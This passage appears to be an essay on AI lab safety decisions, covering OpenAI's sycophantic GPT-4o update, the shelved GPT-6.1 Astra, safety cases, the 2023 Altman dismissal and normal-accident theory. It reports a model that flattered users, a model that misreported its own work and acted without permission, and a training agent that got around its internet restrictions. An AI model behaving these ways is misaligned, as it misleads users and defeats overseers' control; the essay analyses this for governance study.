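AI labs can also learn from experience that a risk is tolerable. Many follow a policy of iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, argued after leaving the company that this was no longer enough. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" with too little care, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when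 it needs to slow down.

For an AI lab, a run of harmless releases is weaker evidence that the next will be safe than a run of safe flights was for NASA. The shuttle was roughly the same machine each time, whereas a new AI model is usually more capable than the last. A safeguard that worked on ten earlier models may fail on the eleventh because that model can find a way around it.

In the months before the Hugging Face break-in, the burden of proof at OpenAI tended to fall on whoever wanted to stop work, as it had on Thiokol's engineers. Executives had answered e-mails about poor monitoring by pointing to the launch schedule, and on 27 June on-call staff decided that a suspicious run did not need to stop.

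### OpenAI's sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. The updated model flattered people, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to launch the update.

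The update combined several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

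OpenAI then considered whether the testers' impressions alone were reason enough to hold back the update, and decided to launch because users had responded well. It rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

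The A/B test should have counted for very little in judging whether the model was sycophantic. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model would probably do at least as well in such a test as a sound one. A good result therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have changed anyone's estimate. The testers' unease was weak evidence, but there was hardly any evidence on that question to weigh against it.

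OpenAI mentioned no urgent deadline in its account, so a short delay to find out what was bothering the testers would probably have caused few problems. In the company's defence, it could reverse the update within days, which limited the harm. Leaders cannot rely on this for every launch, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to change its process so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unreliable personality, could block a launch even if the evidence was only qualitative and the metrics looked good. The company also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

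### Meta's chatbot rules

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages, had allowed them to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine but said the examples of such conversations were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked.

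Almost anyone asked whether a chatbot should flirt with a child would say no. But a lawyer reviewing Meta's rules may have been checking whether they exposed the company to lawsuits, and an engineer whether the company could implement them. Each could assume that someone else had considered whether the rules were right. This is only one possible explanation, because little is public about what each reviewer read.

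Extra reviewers can make a review worse. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 20% of bad passages. Three such reviewers working independently would together miss less than 1% (0.2³). But if each relaxes because two others are also checking, and misses 60%, they will together miss about 22% (0.6³). Meta would then have done slightly better with one reviewer who knew that nobody else would check.

### When a rule begins to bind

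A lab can also avoid a pause by changing the rule that requires it. In its original safety policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would be less able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped when it wrote its first policy.

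This argument is consistent with the stopping rule, because *H* should include only the harm that stopping would prevent. Suppose a delay costs each of two labs $2 million, and either could cause the same $1 billion harm. If only one stops, the other still has an 80% chance of causing the harm, so stopping prevents a fifth of it on average, and the threshold rises from 0.2% to 1%.

But both labs can reason this way. At a risk of 0.5%, the expected harm is $5 million. A lab that stops alone pays $2 million to prevent $1 million of expected harm, so neither lab stops. If they stopped together, they would pay $4 million to prevent all $5 million.

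OpenAI also announced in April 2025 that it might change its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It said it would not do so lightly and would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Critics of Anthropic's change can fairly reply that competition was foreseeable in 2023. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive and rivals are close behind, and Anthropic has now excused itself from pausing under those conditions. The promise barely constrained it while its models were well short of the dangerous thresholds. Still, openly changing a rule is better than keeping it on paper and ignoring it, and Anthropic has continued to delay some work. Later in 2026 it postponed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and said that this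 had nothing to do with any security incident. But outsiders can no longer use the written policy to predict when Anthropic will pause.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release the following month. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had performed worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in alignment tests. The new model was more deceptive about what it had and had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

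One advantage of the model was that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as calling the decision "a trade-off" and saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This time OpenAI treated bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, as it had promised to do after the sycophancy episode.

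The decision was easier than the one in April 2025 because the testers had measurements showing a decline and did not have to rely on a feeling. A model that misreports its own work is also a worse product, so safety and commercial interest largely favoured the same choice. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Sam Altman put the decision in the "normal course" category on CNBC.

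OpenAI also had relatively little to lose by stopping. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and had added two more GPT-6 models the week before. It hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later versions. OpenAI still lost something by cancelling a flagship model the day before its annual developer conference.

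Other stops in 2026 disrupted OpenAI's work more, including the pauses and research delays that followed the Hugging Face break-in. After an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. These decisions show that the company will accept major disruption once its agents have visibly escaped their restrictions. They are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a vague early warning, when stopping might achieve the most.

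### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to go ahead, and inconclusive evidence does not meet it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to building and releasing a model, and argues that developers should be able to explain why they consider each step safe enough.

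Requiring a safety case could have changed the decision on the sycophancy update without the testers having to prove anything. Whoever wrote it would have had to explain how OpenAI knew that the model did not flatter its users, and would have found that no release test covered the question.

On 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed something similar for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", since AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power. A detailed Chinese summary, 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the process:

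1. The team responsible for the run explains how it will train the model to behave, how it will contain it and how it will monitor it.
2. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for gaps in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
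4. If somebody discovers a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the lab starts a plan to pause every affected run.

A senior leader would be directly responsible for each run's safety case, and OpenAI would take this into account in performance reviews. Auditors and internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, could examine the case.

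Assigning someone to dissent gives them a duty to object, which makes objecting less awkward. If each reviewer can veto a run, the lab in effect adopts the threshold of its most cautious reviewer. For example, if the research head would stop a run at a risk of 2% and the head of safety at 0.2%, the run stops at 0.2%. The drawback is more false alarms. If each of three reviewers wrongly blocks 10% of sound runs, independently of the others, the lab will block 27% of them.

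All three reviewers are senior executives of the same company, so they may share a deadline and a view of the consequences of delay. Ideally, Zvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff. He doubts that the full list of measures would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, but thinks it would be far better than current practice.

The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside or outside the company. But by 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. According to Korbak and colleagues, Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers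 whose dismissals are in dispute, had co-led the safety-case programme.

By 1 December, OpenAI had also proposed that labs across the industry demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed capability threshold. A common standard would reduce the competitive disadvantage of stopping alone. But OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the standard, and it wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published, so a lab could easily argue that its model had not reached a threshold it disliked.

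### Testing whether the deciders understand

A safety case is useful only if the person who approves it understands it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that it used to be fairly safe to assume the writers of a safety case understood it, because nobody could produce a good one without understanding the system. Now deadlines leave less time for scrutiny, and AI tools can write a coherent document that no human has properly thought through.

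They propose two additional documents. The first, an Understanding Basis, justifies relying on the safety argument. It has to cover four points:

- The argument is logically sound and hangs together.
- Facts and evidence support it.
- Any simplifications are close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. The proposal calls these "felicitous falsehoods".
- It agrees with what outside sources say, or explains why it does not.

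The second, a Personal Understanding Statement, is a claim that the decision-maker understands enough to make this particular decision, supported by evidence that they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker must also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. Under this method, a feeling of unease is a reason to look for flaws in the argument. OpenAI's testers felt uneasy in April 2025, but no procedure required anyone to find out why.

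The evidence for the method is limited. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a fictional robotics company deciding whether to use an AI coding agent that might secretly work against it, and on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI. They found the method workable, and found that applying it led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone, so nobody knows whether a busy executive would take them or whether passing would lead to better decisions.

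Such tests might have helped before the Challenger launch, because the officials who gave final approval did not know what temperature limit Thiokol had first recommended. They would help less with leaders who understand the risk and accept it because most of the harm would fall on other people. An executive could pass every test and still use a threshold of 2% where the public would want 0.2%.

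## Power struggles and who really decides

Two people can understand a risk equally well and still disagree about whether to accept it. The lab then does what one of them wants, and that person is not always the one with formal authority to decide.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A company's board has formal authority over its managers, but if it knows much less than they do, it usually does best to accept what they propose. The managers then have real authority, although the board could still overrule them.

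In the model, a board and its managers choose among several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The board's preferred project would bring it a benefit of *B*. With probability *E*, the board finds out what every project is worth and picks the one it prefers. Otherwise it learns nothing and relies on the managers, who are informed with probability *e*. If they are, they propose the project they prefer, and the board accepts. That project is worth *aB* to the board on average, where *a* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two sides' interests agree. If nobody is informed, nothing happens. Before subtracting the effort of informing itself, the board can expect a benefit of

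*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eaB*

If the board is informed 20% of the time (*E* = 0.2), the managers are informed 90% of the time, *a* is 0.5 and *B* is 100, then the board's expected benefit is 20 + 36 = 56. Out of 100 decisions, the board makes 20 using its own information and accepts the managers' proposal in 72. In the other 8, neither the board nor the managers know enough to act.

Doubling *E* to 0.4 would raise the board's benefit from 56 to 67, which is worthwhile if the gain of 11 outweighs the burden of the extra work. If *a* were 0.9, the same work would gain the board only 3.8. A board that trusts its managers therefore has little reason to investigate, and may never find out if its trust is misplaced. If the board believes *a* is 0.9 when *a* is really 0.5, it expects a benefit of about 85 but gets 56.

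The board can also lose by investigating more, because managers who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. If doubling *E* cut the managers' chance of being informed from 90% to below about 53%, the board would end up worse off.

In this model, the board accepts proposals blindly because even the managers' favourite project benefits it on average. At an AI lab, that project could be a dangerous release. Aghion and Tirole point out that an uninformed board can still use its formal authority by refusing to approve anything until the managers produce evidence that rules out the harmful option. This works only if the board can check the evidence. Requiring a safety case gives a board roughly this power.

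### Information as a weapon

Managers may prefer an uninformed board. Suppose they get half as much from the board's favourite project as from their own. With the figures above, and ignoring their own effort, they can expect 82% of their maximum benefit when *E* is 0.2 but only 74% when it is 0.4. They therefore gain by withholding relevant facts, which they can do without saying anything false. If the board's favourite gave them 95% as much as their own, they would want the board to know more, since it might find a good project when they had failed to.

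Aghion and Tirole show that a board is more likely to approve a decision after a cursory look when the decision is urgent. Managers with a plan the board would dislike may therefore hold it back until there is little time left, although a suspiciously late proposal can attract extra scrutiny. Directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it.

Aghion and Tirole treat the board and the managers as two people with one aim each. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, instead describes a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, investors, suppliers and customers who want different things. The firm's goals are whatever these groups have bargained for so far. These goals can conflict, because the firm attends to them at different times. A lab may promise resources for safety in one quarter and spend them on a product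 in the next, without anyone having decided to break the promise.

Bargaining takes effort. In the late 1980s the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied influence costs, which are the time people spend trying to sway decisions in their own favour and the bad decisions that result. Suppose two teams want the same block of computing power, worth 40 days of work to either of them. Each team's chance of getting it equals its share of the total time spent lobbying, as in a contest model by Gordon Tullock. In equilibrium each team lobbies for 10 days, so together they spend 20 days, half of what the block is worth.

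Milgrom and Roberts argued that a firm may do better to fix some decisions by rule, or to refuse to hear arguments about them. This saves time, but leaders who stop listening to staff who lobby them will also hear fewer warnings. If they keep listening, they will learn to discount claims that suit the speaker, which can include safety warnings, because a safety team that reports a danger is often also asking for more staff, more time or a veto.

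### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Directors and executives at OpenAI withheld, timed and discounted information in all these ways in November 2023. On the 17th, OpenAI (2023) announced that its board had removed Sam Altman as chief executive because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its ability to exercise its responsibilities. In the model's terms, the directors were accusing Altman of keeping *E* low.

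The board belonged to the non-profit that governed all of OpenAI's activities. Four directors remained after the dismissal. One was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. The four also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

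Sutskever testified about the preparations in October 2025, in a deposition that a forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it was not feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession for other reasons. Sutskever discussed his concerns with the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

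Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing e-mail. He did not send Altman a copy because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She also supplied claims about why Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs, and Sutskever did not check them. The memo suggested people for the directors to talk to, but Sutskever did not know whether they had. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo himself, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

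Keeping the memo from Altman is understandable if Sutskever was right about him, but it also meant that the person best placed to correct any errors in it could not do so.

### What is agreed and what is disputed

Both sides accept that trust had broken down. After Altman's return, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

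There is also little dispute that the directors acted hastily. WilmerHale found that they shortened the timetable and did not hold a full inquiry, warn key stakeholders or give Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the directors' announcement, although WilmerHale judged that the announcement accurately stated the decision and the reasons for it.

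The main dispute is whether Altman deceived people. Several of those involved testified in spring 2026, in co-founder Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI over its move away from its non-profit origins. Toner said that the board's concerns had no single cause but included Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). Murati testified that he would tell one person one thing and someone else the opposite (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director, recalled the board's "extreme concern" that OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT without communicating with the board. Altman attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings" and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

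Some of these witnesses had interests of their own. Murati runs a competing company, and Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him. Sutskever had reason to favour OpenAI, since he still held a financial stake in it when he gave his deposition and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. He nevertheless did not withdraw his criticism of Altman, though he admitted that he had known some of it only second-hand. The jury and judge sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but they were ruling on Musk's claims, not on whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

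People also disagree about how far safety was involved. WilmerHale found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or from the pace of development. According to OODA Loop (2024), Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust". This is strong evidence against the popular theory that the directors had discovered a dangerous new model and acted to stop it.

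But one of the alleged deceptions was about a safety review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. She believed that what he told her was false. A section of Sutskever's memo apparently covers the same episode and names the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed one.

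McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the non-profit board was meaningfully overseeing the business, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to get much higher (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to 97.9 WEVE.

These accounts are compatible with WilmerHale's finding. The directors may have had no complaint about any particular product but still have worried that they could not oversee safety without being able to rely on what Altman told them. Outsiders cannot check this reading against WilmerHale's full report because OpenAI published only a summary.

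### Why the board could not make it last

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make employees work for his successor, and by 21 November it had agreed to take him back.

WilmerHale found that the directors thought the dismissal would ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". But the dismissal "sparked an employee revolt", according to Good Morning America's *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board* (2024).

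Microsoft made the revolt far more dangerous for the board. It was OpenAI's largest investor, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons. He described those days as "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. He feared that employees would leave en masse, and tried to hire Altman and Brockman before they could join a competitor or start one. The American Bazaar reports that within 24 hours Microsoft had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could also take in many of OpenAI's staff. Employees who threaten to resign usually risk being out of work if their colleagues stay, but having a job waiting at Microsoft largely removed that risk.

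An invented example illustrates how much depended on the staff. Suppose the directors valued OpenAI at 60 under Altman, at 100 under a new chief executive if the staff stayed, and at 10 if they left. Dismissing him would be the better choice only if the chance of a mass departure was below 44% (40/90). The directors seem to have thought this chance was very small, but after Microsoft's offer a mass departure was probably close to certain.

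The directors kept the plan secret, so they could not find out how employees would react or win any of them over in advance. Even Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence, testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and had feared that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The directors had made her interim chief executive without her support for the dismissal.

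Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. In principle she was right, since a non-profit created to benefit humanity might do so by closing a dangerous company. But employees were unlikely to accept this from directors who had not explained the danger, and Sutskever thought that destroying OpenAI at that point would "definitely" not serve the mission. Fortune reports that he signed a letter calling for Altman's reinstatement to keep the company from being destroyed. He, Toner and McCauley left the board, which OpenAI has since enlarged and reorganised.

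Aghion and Tirole discuss a similar arrangement, in which managers act without prior approval and the principal can reverse their decisions later only by accepting serious harm. Their example is a president whom a legislature can remove only by impeachment. The principal then steps in only when doing nothing would be more harmful. At OpenAI, stepping in became more harmful as employees and investors came to depend more on Altman, so the board's real authority shrank while its legal powers stayed the same. A power to delay one release would have been much easier to use than a power to dismiss the chief executive, because it would not have forced everyone to take sides about him.

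### The promise of computing power

Staff who control a lab's resources can decide what happens to safety work without rejecting a warning. In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power researchers need to train and test models.

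The team never got close to the promised 20%, according to half a dozen unnamed people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI gave it a much smaller share in the regular budget, which managers revised every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

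OpenAI had never defined how it would measure the computing power it promised the team. One source said the team was not told whether to expect 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. OpenAI had also promised a share only of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If its total computing power doubled every year, a team that received 20% of the July 2023 amount every year would have only 2.5% of the total by the fourth year. At 5% a year, it would have about 0.6%.

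It is therefore difficult to prove that OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024. On the slowest schedule, OpenAI would still have owed the team very little computing power. But it dissolved the team that month, and without an agreed measure nobody could check whether it kept the promise in later years. The refusals are better evidence of the team's standing than the missing 20%, because they show that the team asked for chips it could use and the company preferred to use them elsewhere.

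Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage worsened after Altman's dismissal and return. Sutskever never came back to work, and he had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Another source said the team had been short from the start. Both accounts may be true. Either way, a team does not have a secure budget if its computing power depends on one senior colleague's standing.

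A safety team that cannot run its experiments also has fewer results to support a request for more resources. The team in this case published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but its more ambitious ideas stalled. Nobody can know whether the experiments it could not run would have found anything alarming.

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, so his departure was not necessarily a protest. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then reassigned the team's roughly 25 remaining members and told Axios that it was integrating their work more deeply into its research teams (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that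 other safety researchers had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

The same person can end up on different sides of these disputes. Murati accused Altman of misleading her about a safety review, but Kahn's sources say she also helped decide to refuse the safety team's requests for chips.

### When alarm is a bid for influence

Safety staff compete for influence too. Researchers who believe their work could prevent a catastrophe will nearly always think they need more of the lab's chips, and may be tempted to describe a risk as more certain than it is. They may be sincere and still wrong about how the lab should divide its resources.

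Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match each new model. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, which meant focusing more on models in development than on theories about controlling far more powerful ones later. This is a reasonable approach to AI safety, and leaders who believed in it could have refused some of the Superalignment team's requests in good faith, though they would still have had to explain the public promise.

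The events of November 2023 also gave employees some reason to suspect the directors' motives. In October, Toner had published an article that, as Sutskever recalled, criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. On the weekend after Altman's dismissal, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever opposed it and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all, but he did not know which side had approached the other first. The talks were extremely brief and ended because of practical obstacles. Because they took place after the dismissal, they are weak evidence that the directors dismissed Altman to bring about a merger, but an employee who heard about them could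 still have concluded that safety was a cover for a competitor's takeover.

Leaders have to decide how much to discount a warning from someone who stands to gain by it. Suppose 10 of a lab's next 100 models are dangerous. A tester with nothing to gain raises the alarm about 9 of the dangerous models and 9 of the safe ones, so half of the alarms are real. A tester who also wants more influence raises the alarm about the same 9 dangerous models but about 54 of the safe ones, so only one in seven alarms is real.

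Leaders are right to take the second tester's word less seriously. But if they ignore this tester altogether, they miss 9 real warnings, as many as they would miss by ignoring the disinterested one. An alarm that is real one time in seven still justifies a closer look whenever the effort of checking is small compared with the possible harm. The best response is usually to ask for the logs or have somebody else repeat the test, so that the result doesn't depend on anyone's motives. OpenAI's directors could have checked Sutskever's memo in the same way, by talking to the people it named.

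A chief executive may properly overrule the safety team if the check finds nothing or the danger is too small to justify the delay. He should do so openly and record his reasons, so that a board that disagrees can overrule him. If Murati's account is accurate, Altman instead told a colleague that the lawyers had waived a review when they had not, which would have left the reviewers with no decision to make.

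## Can careful organisation prevent such failures?

Most of the failures described so far look avoidable. A responder at OpenAI could have told senior staff about the agents' message board, and GM's engineers could have asked what a stall did to the airbags. But people who study accidents disagree about how much careful organisation can achieve. Charles Perrow thought some technologies will produce accidents however well people run them. Researchers at Berkeley replied with examples of organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Others think organisation matters less than money and competition, and that even a very well-run AI lab would therefore take too many risks.

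### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow began work on his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), traced such accidents to two properties of a technology. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define them roughly as follows:

- Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect each other in ways nobody planned, and that operators cannot see or immediately understand what is happening.
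- Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects many others, which leaves little time to step in.

A drilling accident in Louisiana in November 1980 had both. An oil rig on Lake Peigneur drilled into the salt mine underneath, and the lake drained within seven hours. The canal that linked it to the Gulf of Mexico ran backwards, and gas from a ruptured well caught fire. Nobody died. According to the encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents*, the people running the separate operations did not understand how the operations were connected and did not communicate adequately. The accident is an awkward example for Perrow because one accurate map shared between the two companies might have prevented it.

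Perrow used "normal" to mean inherent in the system, not necessarily frequent. A *Book Review* of his work quotes him: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Even if he was right that the risk can never be zero, its size still matters. A system with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 63% chance of at least one in a century. At 0.1% a year, the chance is under 10%.

Perrow also argued that adding safeguards can backfire, because each one makes the system more complex. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

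If two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, they fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness lowers this only to about 10. If the third safeguard also causes an accident itself 2 times in 10,000, the system would be safer without it.

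Dulac and colleagues accept this argument about backups but think Perrow overlooked better methods. Engineers can remove a hazard, or loosen the links between parts so that a failure does not spread. They can also limit the damage without foreseeing every cause. For example, a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without listing all the ways it might sink.

### Where AI training and evaluation fall

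AI training is clearly complex in Perrow's sense. *Organizational Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) points out that people often cannot explain why a design choice works even after seeing that it does. It also describes how OpenAI researchers tidying up some code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward used to train a model. The model was meant to give helpful, uplifting answers, but nobody stopped the run, and overnight it learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o was a subtler case, because each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

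The coupling varies more. Staff can pause a training run and resume it from a saved version, so training has some slack if someone is watching. Tests of AI agents have less slack, because agents act quickly and may share a network with other systems. When OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, agents were back on the internet by the next day. After releasing a model, a lab has some slack only while the model stays on the lab's own servers.

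Much of this coupling is a choice. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) explain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately kept it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping planes far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. A lab could similarly run hacking tests on machines with no physical connection to any other network. That would remove one route to an outside company, whereas another monitoring tool would only add a layer that might fail. But isolated tests are less convenient and probably less realistic.

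### How well the theory predicts accidents

Leveson and colleagues found that accident rates often do not match Perrow's theory, which predicts more accidents in the industries he classed as complex and tightly coupled. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in this group, but no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. He classed manufacturing as much less prone to such accidents, yet many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems' complexity from a rough idea of how often they had accidents.

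Accident rates also depend on how hard people have worked to prevent accidents, so a low rate does not prove that a technology is simple. If that work made flying safe, it might make other complex technologies safe too.

### High-reliability organisations

High-reliability organisations run hazardous technology with far fewer accidents than one would expect. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls starting to study them at Berkeley in the mid-1980s with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, soon joined the group. They chose the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, and asked why these had not failed.

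On the carriers, decisions normally followed rank, but in an emergency they passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Sailors also worked in pairs, so that one could watch what the other did. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, a management scholar, later helped to turn such findings into five principles:

1. Preoccupation with failure: people treat small errors and near misses as signs that something is wrong.
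2. Reluctance to simplify: they distrust convenient labels, such as GM's "customer convenience".
3. Sensitivity to operations: managers follow what is actually happening on the front line, and do not assume that it matches the plan.
4. Commitment to resilience: the organisation trains for surprises and keeps resources in reserve for them.
5. Deference to expertise: in a crisis, the people who know most about the problem decide, whatever their rank.

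The sociologist Ron Westrum offered a simpler way to judge an organisation, by how its members treat information. He distinguished three types of culture:

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders care about most | Their own power | Rules and departments | The mission |
| When someone brings bad news | They punish the messenger | They ignore the messenger | They welcome it and train people to bring it |
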